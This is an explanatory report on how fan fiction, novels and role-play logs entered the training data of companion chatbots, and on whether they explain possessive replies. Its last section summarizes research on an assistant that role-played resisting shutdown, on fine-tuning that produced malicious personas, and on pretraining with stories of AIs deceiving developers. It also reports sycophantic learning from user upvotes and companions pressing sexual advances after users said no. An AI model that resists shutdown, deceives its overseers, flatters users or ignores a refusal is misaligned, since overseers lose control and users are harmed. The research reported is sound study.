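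It is less clear how much of AO3 the crawl captured. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture* puts the archive at 32 billion words in 2019, compared with 4.2 billion in English Wikipedia, and asserts that "most, if not all" of those words were in the Common Crawl data that OpenAI used. But Common Crawl copies only part of the web, a share that its main crawl engineer calls "very, very small" in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024).

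A rough calculation also makes the claim doubtful. AO3's 32 billion words are about 42 billion tokens. OpenAI had about 410 billion tokens of Common Crawl text for GPT-3 after filtering, so all of AO3 would have made up about a tenth of it. Wettig and colleagues found that creative writing of every kind made up less than a fifth of that share. OpenAI used a different filter and older crawls, so the comparison does not rule the claim out, but a partial copy seems much more likely.

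Developers could also get fan fiction from sources other than Common Crawl. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) describes a collection of 5.8 million FanFiction.net stories by 1.4 million authors, which its creators released for research on identifying anonymous writers. Wolska and colleagues crawled every public work on AO3 for their research on violence warnings. Hobbyists were working with AO3 text even earlier. The *‘GPT-2 fiction’ directory*, an online archive of experiments with OpenAI's 2019 model, includes a scrape of AO3 text from December 2019 and a version of GPT-2 named after AO3 from January 2020.

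The largest known scrape appeared in 2025, when a user called nyuuzyou posted about 12.6 million AO3 works on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. According to the accompanying *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, the scrape covered publicly accessible works with ID numbers from 1 to 63,200,000. The scrape contained most of the archive at the time.

Unlike an ordinary web crawl, the scrape stored each story's rating, warnings and relationships separately from its text. A developer could use the warnings to leave out every work with a rape warning, or to select only those works.

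According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, the website PaperDemon first reported on the datasets on April 15, 2025. By April 23, copyright complaints had got them removed or disabled, but nyuuzyou had already uploaded them again. The disabled Hugging Face page shows 2,244 downloads in a month, but that count does not show who downloaded the files or whether anyone trained a model on them.

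### The omegaverse test

In 2023, fans found evidence of their stories in Sudowrite, a paid tool that suggests text to fiction writers and then ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. The journalist Rose Eveleth reported in *Wired* that the tool could write omegaverse fiction, whose alphas, omegas and heats come from a fan community. *New currents*, an article in the journal *Transformative Works and Cultures*, says this surprised both the tool's users and its creator. Some fans responded by restricting their AO3 stories to people with accounts.

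The test works because the omegaverse's biological rules are so specific. A model could learn that lovers get jealous from many kinds of writing, but if it uses these rules correctly, it must have learned them from text about the omegaverse, unless the user's prompt supplied them.

That text could have come from sources other than AO3. Fan wikis, online discussions and self-published novels also explain or use the trope, though Gizmodo argues that Sudowrite could have learned it only from a very large amount of fan fiction. A Sudowrite representative told the magazine that the models had trained on online text from 2011 through 2019, when all these sources existed. The test shows that the models learned the trope, but not how many stories they learned it from.

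A more exact test would measure how well a model predicts each next word in AO3 stories published before and after its training cutoff, matched for length and subject. If the model predicted the older stories better, it probably trained on some of them.

Sudowrite is designed to write whatever fiction its users want. Its omegaverse output shows that a model can learn a relationship script from fan fiction well enough to reproduce it on request.

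### Role-play logs

Role-play logs resemble companion chat more closely than novels do. Many role-play forums are public, so web crawls can collect their threads. Each turn in these threads is often a paragraph or more. Wettig and colleagues assigned 8.3 percent of their cleaned web text to a category that combines comment sections and discussion forums, but they did not count role-play separately.

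Text extraction can also remove turns from forum role-play before training. The Pile's developers extracted text from pages linked from Reddit using Newspaper, a program designed to extract the main article from a page. On a forum thread, it may keep one post and discard the others. The training data would then include one character's speech but not what provoked it or how the other character responded. The Pile's one dedicated collection of chat logs keeps conversations intact, but they are about the Ubuntu operating system.

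People who wanted a good role-play model therefore had to collect the conversations themselves. The existing academic datasets covered fantasy adventures and Dungeons & Dragons. In December 2022, a community called PygmalionAI began asking users of Character.AI to donate their chats. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes a small browser program that copied a user's conversations and the characters' descriptions. Users sent the copies to a central server.

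The public version has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters and about 1.05 million messages. It leaves out chats whose donors did not agree to publication. PygmalionAI collected the logs to fine-tune its own Pygmalion role-play models. One of these, Pygmalion-6B, started from GPT-J, so its training data included the Pile's books and web pages as well as role-play chat.

A few enthusiasts wrote much of PIPPA. The median conversation has 10 turns, but the average has 40 and the longest has 11,491. That longest conversation contains about 1 percent of all the messages, so the habits of one user and one character could noticeably affect a model trained on the whole set.

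Gosling and Dale report that the most common character categories were anime, fantasy and action, which they attribute partly to the many anime fans in their community. These labels do not measure romance or jealousy, since an anime character may be a devoted girlfriend, an obsessive lover or not a love interest at all. The team tried to remove personal information but did not check all the logs, and they warn that some may contain unsuitable material.

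### From a log to a training example

This invented example shows how a developer might use such a log. The character, Adrian, is a possessive crime boss. When the user writes that she is going out with friends, he asks who will be there and tells her to stay home.

1. The developer takes the character's description, greeting and saved messages from the record. PIPPA uses placeholders for the names of the user and the character, so the developer replaces these with actual names.
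2. A program joins the description and messages into one text, in order, and marks who wrote each message. If the text is too long for the model, the program usually drops the oldest messages.
3. The program chooses one of Adrian's replies as the target. Everything before it, including the user's message about her friends, becomes the context.
4. The model predicts the reply one token at a time. After each prediction, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in the log.
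5. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the logged reply more likely in that context, then moves on to Adrian's next reply. A conversation of 40 messages provides about 20 of these targets.

Developers often tell the program to ignore errors in predicting the user's words. The quantity it tries to reduce, called the loss, is then

L = −Σ mₜ · ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it based on all the earlier tokens. The mask mₜ is 1 for Adrian's tokens and 0 for everyone else's. If the model assigns the first word of his reply a probability of 1 percent, that word adds 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 5 percent would reduce this to 3.0.

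Because of the mask, the model learns to write the partner's lines but gets no direct practice at writing the user's. The user's lines are still in its context, so it learns how Adrian responds to them. If users in the logs often hesitate and their partners often insist, the model learns to insist when a user hesitates. The character description is also in the context, so the model may learn to do this mainly when the description calls for a possessive character. Training on varied characters with accurate descriptions should encourage that distinction, while vague descriptions could teach the model that partners in general behave this way.

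A novel has no such division of roles. A model pretrained on *Jane Eyre* learns to continue Jane's lines, Rochester's lines and the narration, and nothing marks any of them as the model's own part. A role-play log may therefore influence a companion chatbot more than a novel excerpt of the same length, although only training experiments can test this.

### How one chatbot's habits reach another

PIPPA is "partially synthetic" because the Character.AI chatbot wrote one side of every conversation. Its messages were generally longer than the users', so it probably wrote most of the words. A model trained on the characters' replies in PIPPA therefore learns to imitate Character.AI's chatbot.

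The new model can learn Character.AI's behavior from these logs whatever caused it, even if PygmalionAI's developers have no romance novels and know nothing about Character.AI's methods. If Character.AI's chatbot acted jealous, the logs would contain that jealousy whether it came from romance novels in pretraining, engagement training or a user's character description.

Gosling and Dale suggest that Character.AI's messages were long because the company had trained its model on good role-play writing, but this is a guess based on the length of the replies. If they are right, human role-players influenced Character.AI's model, whose replies then influenced Pygmalion. People who publish their chats with Pygmalion could pass the same habits on again.

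Users also affect which replies end up in the logs. Character.AI let them discard a reply and ask for another, so a log that keeps only the final choice contains more of what users liked. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's replies are jealous, and users keep all of these but reject half of the others. Jealous replies will then make up about 4 percent of the log. If a new chatbot copies that rate and its users choose the same way, the next log will have nearly 8 percent. If users reject jealous replies more often than others, jealous replies will become rarer with each generation. These numbers are illustrative, and PIPPA's published statistics do not show which replies users rejected.

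This makes it difficult to trace a jealous reply to its source. Finding no romance fiction in a companion's fine-tuning data does not rule it out as an indirect cause. If the data includes jealous role-play logs, a researcher still has to explain why the earlier chatbot wrote jealous replies.

### What is still hidden

Even a complete list of titles would not show how much of the material is abusive. BookCorpus's romance folder may include many gentle courtships, and a count of romances would miss any possessive lovers in the 600 files labeled "Vampires" and the 766 labeled "New Adult".

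The amount of a text in training data is also a poor measure of its effect. A novel may appear once among trillions of tokens, while a popular story may appear in many copies. Later fine-tuning may strengthen or suppress what the model learned from them. PIPPA is very small compared with the Pile, but training on it last, with the character's replies as targets, may change how a model converses more than thousands of pretraining novels did.

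For current commercial models, researchers often lack even a list of the training sources. OpenAI described two of GPT-3's sources only as collections of books from the internet. Lawsuits have since revealed some information. In a June 2025 ruling in a case brought by authors against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including the Books3 collection, and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The ruling does not break these books down by genre or show how much any one book contributed to a model.

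In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for the summaries of training data that developers of general-purpose models must provide. Under the template, developers list the websites from which they collected the most text. Such a list could show that a company had crawled AO3 or Wattpad, but not which stories it kept after filtering.

For now, users of companion apps have little evidence of how much fan fiction is in the training data. In *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape*, Tomlinson (2026) studied online discussions among fans of three video games and users of Character.AI and a similar app, Talkie. One Character.AI user called the service "interactive Wattpad," and fan fiction writers worried that such apps had been trained on their stories without permission. The chatbots' resemblance to fan fiction is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but users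 could also produce it themselves by creating characters from fan fiction and writing to them in its style.

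## Early products built on fiction-trained models

AI Dungeon has the most complete public record of any product trained on fiction. It is a text game in which the player types any action and a language model continues the story. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, released the first version in April 2019. Players take turns writing with the model, as people do with a companion chatbot, although Walton did not design it as a companion. Outsiders have examined the stories he trained it on. Chai Research named the fiction-trained model behind its companion app, while Replika and Character.AI have disclosed less.

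### How Walton trained AI Dungeon

Walton's first version ran on the smallest GPT-2 model, and its stories soon stopped making sense. In November 2019, OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, Walton switched to this model and fine-tuned it on stories from chooseyourstory.com, a site where readers choose what the main character does next. *Here Be Dragons*, a short article about the game, reports that he used 30 megabytes of text, or roughly fifty novels' worth. This was less than a thousandth of the text OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-2.

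Walton published his method with the game's code, in *AIDungeon2*, and described some of the settings elsewhere:

1. He downloaded branching stories and kept 93 that were written in the second person ("You search for food"), so that the game would address the player as the main character.
2. He stored each story as a tree, in which every choice leads to a result and then to further choices.
3. A program turned the trees into one long text file of playthroughs. Each begins with the story's opening, followed by a choice on a line starting with ">", the result of that choice, the next choice, and so on.
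4. He trained GPT-2 on this file with eight graphics processors, using 32 passages at a time. He ran about 1,000 training steps but preferred the model from step 550, after about two passes through the roughly 8 million tokens.

The fine-tuning file looks more like a role-play log than a novel does, because one party acts and the other describes what happens. The game kept this format during play. Walton told Game Developer that the game rewrote the player's input in the second person. With each new input, it also sent the model the story's opening and the previous ten inputs. The model was thus always continuing text that resembled its fine-tuning data, which probably made it more likely to draw on those 93 stories.

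### Tracing characters from the file into the game

In June 2020, Walton's company, Latitude, began offering paying subscribers a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3, a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as the one Walton had first fine-tuned. But some writers at chooseyourstory.com noticed that their characters' names still came up suspiciously often in the game.

In May 2021, a critic of the company checked this against the training file. Aurora explains in *AuroraPurgatio* that Walton had deleted the file from the game's public code repository in December 2019, but that the repository still held the earlier version. Walton had also confirmed on Twitter that the game was trained on the file.

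Aurora used six unusual names from the file as tracers: the svelk (a race of dark elves) and the characters Doctor Kovas, Doctor Kessel, Lord Rostov, Kyros and Count Grey. These characters were already a running joke among players because they appeared so often. Aurora typed references to them into the game and reports that all three of the game's models, including Dragon, tended to put them in the same situations as the original stories did.

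The svelk's appearance in the model's output is unusually direct evidence of carry-over, in which patterns from particular training texts appear in what a model writes. It is more specific evidence than Sudowrite's omegaverse output, because hardly anyone had written about the svelk outside the stories in the training data.

Such evidence is stronger when a detail appears much more often in the output of a model trained on the text than in the output of a model trained without it. Suppose a model trained on the file mentions the svelk in one story out of 100, and a model trained without it does so in one out of a million. The first model is then 10,000 times as likely to mention it in a given story. If jealous replies make up 3 percent of the first model's output and 2 percent of the second's, the first is only 1.5 times as likely to give a jealous reply. These numbers are illustrative, but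 they show why a possessive remark usually cannot identify a source the way an odd name can.

Aurora did not count how often the names appeared or run the same prompts on an untuned GPT-3, and typing "Doctor Kovas" gives the model a strong cue. Walton's confirmation came before GPT-3 existed, so the names are Aurora's main evidence that Latitude had used the file again. But the stories were on a public website, so OpenAI could have collected them during pretraining instead. The names probably came from these writers' stories either way, but if the model learned them in pretraining, the result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning.

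In April 2021, Latitude started filtering players' stories for sexual content involving minors. Aurora also wanted to show that the company was punishing players for material like that in its own training file. The file does contain graphic violence and sexual abuse, but this does not establish Aurora's conclusion that the file was the primary source of such material in the game, because players wrote part of every story and GPT-2 had also learned from millions of web pages.

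The audit provides even less evidence about romance. Walton chose the stories for their grammar, and Aurora's excerpts are mostly fantasy and horror. The characters kept their old roles as well as their names, so the model had learned something about how those particular villains behave. A companion model that had learned an abusive script would instead have to apply it to a character with a new name, when a user mentioned something as ordinary as a party. Aurora could have come closer to testing this by describing Doctor Kovas's job and situation without naming him, and checking whether the model still made him a kidnapper.

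### Why Chai chose novels

The Chai app, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used a language model fine-tuned on novels and other literature. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which started from GPT-J, an open model that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. The paper reports that the developers could have fine-tuned on dialogue instead, but standard conversational datasets led to "bland and uninteresting responses," while literature led to more captivating ones.

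A plausible explanation is that novelists usually cut lines such as "That sounds nice" and keep the dialogue in which somebody wants or hides something. A model trained to predict likely replies in ordinary chat will often produce such lines, because they fit almost anything. A jealous lover is an easy way to make a conversation interesting, so the quality that Chai's developers wanted may have come with some of the behavior that users of companion chatbots complain about. Irvine and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

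"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" gives no figures for its comparison of literature with dialogue data. Its live tests compare the fiction-trained chatbot with and without engagement scoring, so the reported increases of up to 70 percent in conversation length and more than 30 percent in user retention measure the effect of the scoring, not the effect of the novels.

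Anyone could download the fiction-trained model lit-6B and use it commercially. Its model card, a page describing how the model was made, dates from November 8, 2021, and lists the training data as 2 gigabytes of "light novels, erotica, and annotated literature" (Hakurei, 2021, *lit-6B*). Light novels are short, often illustrated Japanese novels with much the same audience as anime and manga.

Two gigabytes is about 3,500 novels of 100,000 words, or more than sixty times the size of AI Dungeon's file. Irvine and colleagues describe the model's training data as novels and literature, including screenplays and dialogue, without mentioning the erotica. Although the Pile's creators had left out Literotica, a chatbot built on lit-6B still had erotica in its training data because Hakurei added some at the next stage.

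The annotations may also have made a difference. According to PromptLayer's *lit-6B*, a third-party summary of the model, some of the literature came from Project Gutenberg, and users could request a genre and style with labels like those in the training data. A model trained this way can learn which behavior belongs to which kinds of story, information that fan fiction loses when software strips its tags. Irvine and colleagues do not report using the labels in their chatbots. Without labels, the model would have had to infer the kind of story from the character description and the conversation.

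Hakurei's description gives no titles or breakdown by genre, so the shares of romance and of stories with a controlling lover are unknown. Erotica may depict enthusiastic consent, coercion or both. Lit-6B is therefore good evidence that a company built companions on fiction, but it does little to show that they were built on abusive scripts.

Because GPT-J and lit-6B are both public, researchers could test whether lit-6B writes more possessive replies than GPT-J. Such a comparison is rarely possible with commercial companions. They would also need a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on 2 gigabytes of other text, to show whether any difference came from the fiction or from additional training. A similar test on Lit-125M, a much smaller model with the same stated training data, would take less compute.

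A jealous Chai character could have other explanations even if lit-6B turned out to be more possessive. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reported that the app's ready-made characters included a "possessive girlfriend," whose users had presumably asked for possessiveness. The article followed the suicide of a Belgian man who had talked with a Chai chatbot for six weeks. Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder, told Vice that EleutherAI's model was not to blame because Chai had done all the work to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging." He thus attributed the cause to changes made after pretraining, but those changes include both the training on novels and the engagement scoring.

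### What Replika disclosed

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, launched the app in 2017, and its engineers have described several of the models behind it. None of the descriptions mentions fine-tuning on novels, fan fiction or role-play logs.

| Period | Model | Training data on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Models trained from scratch | About 50 million exchanges from Twitter; users' chats with their likes and dislikes; small paid and public dialogue sets |
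| Before 2020 | CakeChat, an in-house model | Not given in the accounts used here |
| From 2020 | GPT-3, through OpenAI's paid service | OpenAI's web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| From about 2021 | GPT-2, in increasingly large versions | Twitter dialogues, then GPT-3 replies that users had liked |
| About 2023 | A language model that the company did not name | More than 100 million dialogues, user feedback and several hundred safety examples |

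The 2017 entry comes from a Time.Graphics timeline that links to the company's own slides and posts. Dewey's essay *Replika and Virtual Friends*, written when Replika was adopting GPT-3, is the source for CakeChat's place in the sequence.

The best documented change is Replika's move away from GPT-3. In the 2021 slides *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How We Gave Up the OpenAI API"), Fedorenko explains how Replika's engineers replaced it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Twitter dialogues, trying versions with 117 million, 345 million and 774 million parameters, and judged each by the share of its replies that users upvoted.

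The engineers had also saved GPT-3's earlier replies to Replika users, along with the users' votes. They trained GPT-2 on the replies that users had upvoted, and later did the same with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Fedorenko reports that the result beat OpenAI's service in quality.

Replika's model learned partly from another company's model, much as Pygmalion learned from Character.AI's. GPT-3's training data included two collections of books, so anything it had picked up from romance novels could have reached Replika through the upvoted replies, even though Replika's engineers never used a novel. The web pages used to train GPT-2 could also have included fiction. The tweets contained real people's jealousy, which would look much the same in a chatbot's replies as jealousy learned from fiction.

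Users' votes on replies would also have changed the mixture. In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated post written after ChatGPT's release, Replika acknowledged that users upvote replies that agree with them, and that the model may learn to agree too much. An overly agreeable companion is in one way the opposite of a controlling one, since it would not object to what a user wears. But if a user enjoys having a jealous partner, it could act jealous whenever they want.

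The same post gives the fullest account of Replika's filters. Software sorted messages from users and the chatbot into five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. The company used these labels to remove unsuitable replies and help choose an answer that fit the user's relationship with the companion. For self-harm, it used prewritten replies. The engineers had also fine-tuned the model on several hundred sample answers about subjects such as racism, sexism, violence and abuse, which they said worked "reasonably well in short contexts."

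None of the five categories is for controlling behavior. A threat might count as unsafe, but "I'd rather you stayed home with me tonight" contains no insult or violence, and a classifier could easily label it romantic. The post doesn't explain how the company distinguished unsafe messages from romantic ones.

Replika was limiting erotic role-play by early 2023, after complaints that its companions made sexual advances to users who had said no. It later restored the feature for some users. The company has not published the texts from which its companions learned erotic or romantic role-play, the full list of sources for the 100 million dialogues, or the instructions its models received.

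### What Character.AI disclosed

Character.AI opened its public beta in 2022. On December 5, Bello (2022), a member of its team, wrote on Twitter that the company had "trained/aligned" its own models from scratch, although many people assumed it used OpenAI's. Bello said the models were already producing more than a billion words a day for over 350,000 user-made characters. Training from scratch meant that the company chose all of the pretraining text itself, but Bello did not name any of it.

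When the venture capital firm a16z announced its investment, it praised the model for a "conversational empathy that captures and holds the consumer's attention." An investor's praise is poor evidence of how a model behaves, but it suggests that the company's backers valued emotional style and holding attention together, which makes it harder to attribute either one to the training data alone.

Later disclosures were mostly about engineering. *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) summarizes a company post about its early work, including a way to compress the data that processors exchange during training. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes a later family of in-house models, the smallest of which has 13 billion parameters. Neither article identifies the books, websites or conversations used to train the models.

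Neither the training data for the first Character.AI model nor the method the company used to align it is public. This matters because many of the best-known complaints about possessive companions concern Character.AI.

### Why small companies used lightly filtered models

Cost was the most obvious practical reason for early developers to avoid the most advanced commercial models. When Walton released the GPT-2 version of AI Dungeon, every new session required a five-gigabyte download, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days. His university's laboratory paid it, and Walton took the game offline until fans helped him distribute the model more cheaply.

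Replika had a different cost problem, which was the number of replies it had to generate. Fedorenko writes that the system needed to handle 200 requests a second and draft ten candidate replies for each, or 2,000 drafts a second, of which users would see at most a tenth. A company that pays another firm by the word also pays for the discarded drafts, while one that runs its own small model pays only for the computers. Replika's engineers also limited inputs and outputs to about 100 tokens each, which further reduced computing but left the model with little of the earlier conversation.

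Limited access was the second drawback Fedorenko listed. OpenAI's customers could send text to GPT-3 and receive text back, but Replika's engineers wanted to experiment on the model directly. With GPT-2 or GPT-J, developers had all the parameters and could continue training the model on any text. EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, warns that the model may generate harmful or offensive text and is not meant for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. The warning doesn't specify what text to use for fine-tuning, so a developer could literally comply with it by using erotica and light novels instead of counseling transcripts.

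The last drawback Fedorenko listed was having to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. Time.Graphics' *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence* attributes the move away from GPT-3 mainly to OpenAI's restrictions on adult content and erotic role-play. GPT-2 and GPT-J were base models, so they would continue a threat as readily as a love scene.

Kuyda made a similar complaint about later commercial models. According to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), which summarizes a May 2025 interview, she found closed models unusable for Replika because their developers had trained them too heavily on human ratings. Open models such as Meta's Llama solved the problem. Her objection was partly about tone, since a model trained to be a careful assistant tends to sound like one even when playing a girlfriend.

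Chai Research said it used fiction to get livelier prose. This fit what its customers wanted, which according to the company's blog was conversation, storytelling and role-play. Other developers also trained models on fiction, such as *Genji-JP 6B*, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on Japanese web novels, though it was made for writing stories rather than for chat.

These reasons help explain the models' weak safeguards without assuming that anyone wanted an abusive companion. They also make it harder to blame fiction, because a company that chose lit-6B got a model trained on novels and erotica, with no refusal training. If its chatbot ignored a user's "no," the cause could be a script learned from the novels or a lack of training to respect a refusal. The second explanation would also apply to a base model never fine-tuned on fiction.

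### What the products run on in 2026

All three companion companies have since changed their models. Replika now says on its help pages that it combines its own language models with other companies' models and scripted dialogue. It does not name the other companies' models there, so a user cannot tell which model generated a particular reply.

Character.AI's founders left for Google in August 2024. According to Sacra's *Character.AI pivots from models to product*, the company then switched, as it had said it would, from developing its own models to using other firms' models, including open ones from Meta and DeepSeek. A 2026 profile, AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, still lists Kaiju as part of Character.AI's research. It also describes Lorebook, a new feature that lets character creators attach backstories and world history for use across chats. Users can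 therefore give a character a great deal of fiction while it is running, whatever the model learned in training.

Chai began with a single fiction-trained model and later offered a large, changing collection. Latent Space, a technology newsletter and podcast, reports that the company invited outside developers to submit models and was deploying more than 100 a week. Two people using the app on the same day might therefore talk to models with different training data. A complaint about "Chai" from 2025 may have little to do with lit-6B.

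The newer open models were trained on far more text than GPT-J, and their developers have usually trained them to follow instructions and refuse some requests before a companion company receives them. A chatbot's jealous reply in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the novels that Chai's developers chose in 2023. New models could still pick up some of the older habits if companies train them on saved conversations, but none of the three companies has published enough about its current training data for outsiders to check.

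## Experiments on what models learn from fiction

AI Dungeon's models reproduced odd names from the stories they were trained on. Several experiments bear on the harder question of whether models apply what they learn from stories to new characters and situations. None involved training a model on romance novels, but together they give a fairly good idea of when models do this.

### Carry-over as a prediction

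As a simplification, suppose that a language model predicts the next words by weighing which genre it is continuing and what usually happens next in each genre. The chance of a possessive reply is then a sum over genres:

P(possessive | context) = Σ P(genre | context) × P(possessive | genre)

The chance of a possessive reply depends on how strongly the context suggests a genre and how often that genre has a possessive reply at that point in the text. In an invented example with two genres, possessive replies make up 30 percent of replies in romance and 1 percent in everything else.

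| Context | Weight on romance | Contribution of romance | Contribution of other text | Chance of a possessive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant chat | 0.02 | 0.02 × 30% = 0.6% | 0.98 × 1% = 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Companion scene | 0.80 | 0.80 × 30% = 24.0% | 0.20 × 1% = 0.2% | 24.2% |

Both rows are for the same model, so the change in context alone makes a possessive reply about fifteen times as likely. A model could therefore seem harmless as an assistant and still act jealous when playing a boyfriend.

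On this account, what the romances in the training data depict matters more than how many there are. Doubling the amount of romance would roughly double the odds that the model gives to romance in any context. In the companion scene, those odds would rise from 4:1 to 8:1, but the chance of a possessive reply would rise only from 24 to 27 percent, because the scene already looked like romance. Halving the share of possessive replies within romance, from 30 to 15 percent, would cut the chance to 12 percent.

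Real models have no list of genres and can blend a love story with an advice column. Later training can also change both factors. The account still helps sort the experiments, since some change the context and others change what the model has learned.

### Tracing a role back to its sources

Researchers can investigate where a reply came from by estimating which training passages made it more likely. Influence functions approximate how much the reply's probability would change if a given passage had slightly more weight in training, which lets researchers rank passages without retraining the model for each one.

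*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the method to an early AI assistant with 52 billion parameters that had role-played resisting shutdown. The training passages that most influenced that response were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with a desire to preserve itself. One was about a human's survival instinct, so the model seems to have applied a human motive to an AI.

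In a much smaller model, with 810 million parameters, most of the top passages shared words with the reply but had nothing to do with the subject. If this holds for romance, a small companion model, such as the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Replika tried, would be more likely to repeat a hero's phrases than to adopt his way of treating people, which larger models might do.

When the 52-billion-parameter assistant played a superintelligent AI, the training passages that influence functions ranked as most influential were almost all articles warning about powerful AI. A model can apparently learn a role from descriptions of it, even disapproving ones. By the same logic, a leaflet about the warning signs of a controlling partner could teach a model how such a partner talks. Only someone with access to the model and its training data could test this, by using influence functions to rank the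 passages that contributed most to a jealous reply.

Other researchers have looked for learned characters inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance. The model then began giving malicious answers on other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

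To find the cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened or weakened these while the model was writing, a technique called steering. The ten features that most affected the malicious behavior were mostly about characters and tone. Four of the ten have labels that mention fiction, and two of those mention fan fiction.

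The most powerful feature is labeled "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships." The web passages that Wang and colleagues print for it are not about dark romance, although the label sounds like a description of that genre. They include captured German airmen laughing about their attacks and a list of sexist remarks by public figures. Steering GPT-4o with the feature made it talk like a comically evil villain rather than a jealous boyfriend.

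Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that narrow fine-tuning can strengthen one of them because it makes the training answers easier to predict. The model then shows that character's other habits too. If a company trained its companion on passionate declarations of love, the easiest character to strengthen might be a possessive lover, even if none of the declarations was possessive. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

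### Why the form of the text matters

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text such characters might come from. They studied four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and found 25 features that could make a well-behaved model malicious. They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly the pages activated most of these features.

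The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, dark role-play, and writing about coercive control and submission, some of it first-person accounts of abuse. Few pages of adult content activated the features, but those that did activated them strongly. This is the most direct link so far between a model's "bad characters" and the material of dark romance. The evidence shows only a resemblance, because the companies behind the four models have not published their training data and Vetter and colleagues had to substitute another collection.

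They then tested whether such pages cause the behavior. For three features, they selected up to 1,000 of the top pages, had a model write a matching question for each, and fine-tuned on the pairs. At most 4.6 percent of answers were malicious, and in that case 32 percent were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these produced up to 10.4 percent malicious answers, in a model that stayed mostly coherent. Synthetic pairs based on random pages produced 4.0 percent in the same model, so the subject of the pages mattered as well as the form of the training pairs.

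Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on human-written code, math solutions and answers to general questions, many of them faulty. After they excluded models that had become too incoherent, fewer than 1 percent of the remaining models' answers were malicious. Neither team trained on whole stories, but both results are evidence against the idea that a modest amount of human prose, added late in training, will make a chatbot behave like a character in that prose.

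Role-play logs, unlike novels, are already conversations, and in PIPPA, the collection of donated Character.AI chats, a chatbot wrote the character's lines. Such logs therefore have both properties that might explain the stronger effect of the synthetic pairs. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style was responsible. They suggest that the pairs may lead a model to connect a character it already knows with its own role as an assistant. If so, a model could learn about the possessive lover from novels and learn from role-play logs to act like him as a companion.

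### Stories about AI in pretraining

These fine-tuning studies all start with a finished model, so they provide little evidence about the effects of fiction that is present from the start of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to test how writing about AI affects their behavior. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models' training texts differed in their content about AI.

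For two of the versions, the researchers added synthetic documents that made up about 1 percent of the data. These included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and plot summaries. In one version, the AIs in the documents behaved badly, for instance by deceiving their developers. In the other, they considered behaving badly but decided against it. The test gave the model, in the role of an AI assistant, thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions for each.

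| Pretraining data | Bad choices, dilemmas covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good conduct had a large effect that spread to new dilemmas, while the effect of describing bad conduct was small and did not spread. Part of this difference probably arose because ordinary web text already contains many stories of dangerous AIs, so adding more changed little. Stories of possessive lovers may also be so common that adding more would change little.

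The good behavior also persisted through the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. After both models received the same instruction and safety training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary data made bad choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one whose data included documents depicting well-behaved AIs. Adding those documents only in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

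Actual stories improved the assistant's choices much less than these documents did. Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token, a made-up symbol in the model's vocabulary. The special-token stories helped somewhat when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was the special token.

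The researchers offer two explanations, that the documents closely resembled the test questions and that the stories spent most of their words on plot and scenery. Both apply to romance novels. A 100,000-word novel may have only a few pages in which the hero objects to the heroine's friends, and none in which a chatbot does. The special-token result suggests that a model may learn a character's conduct from stories but show it mainly when the prompt casts it as that character, which every character description in a companion app does.

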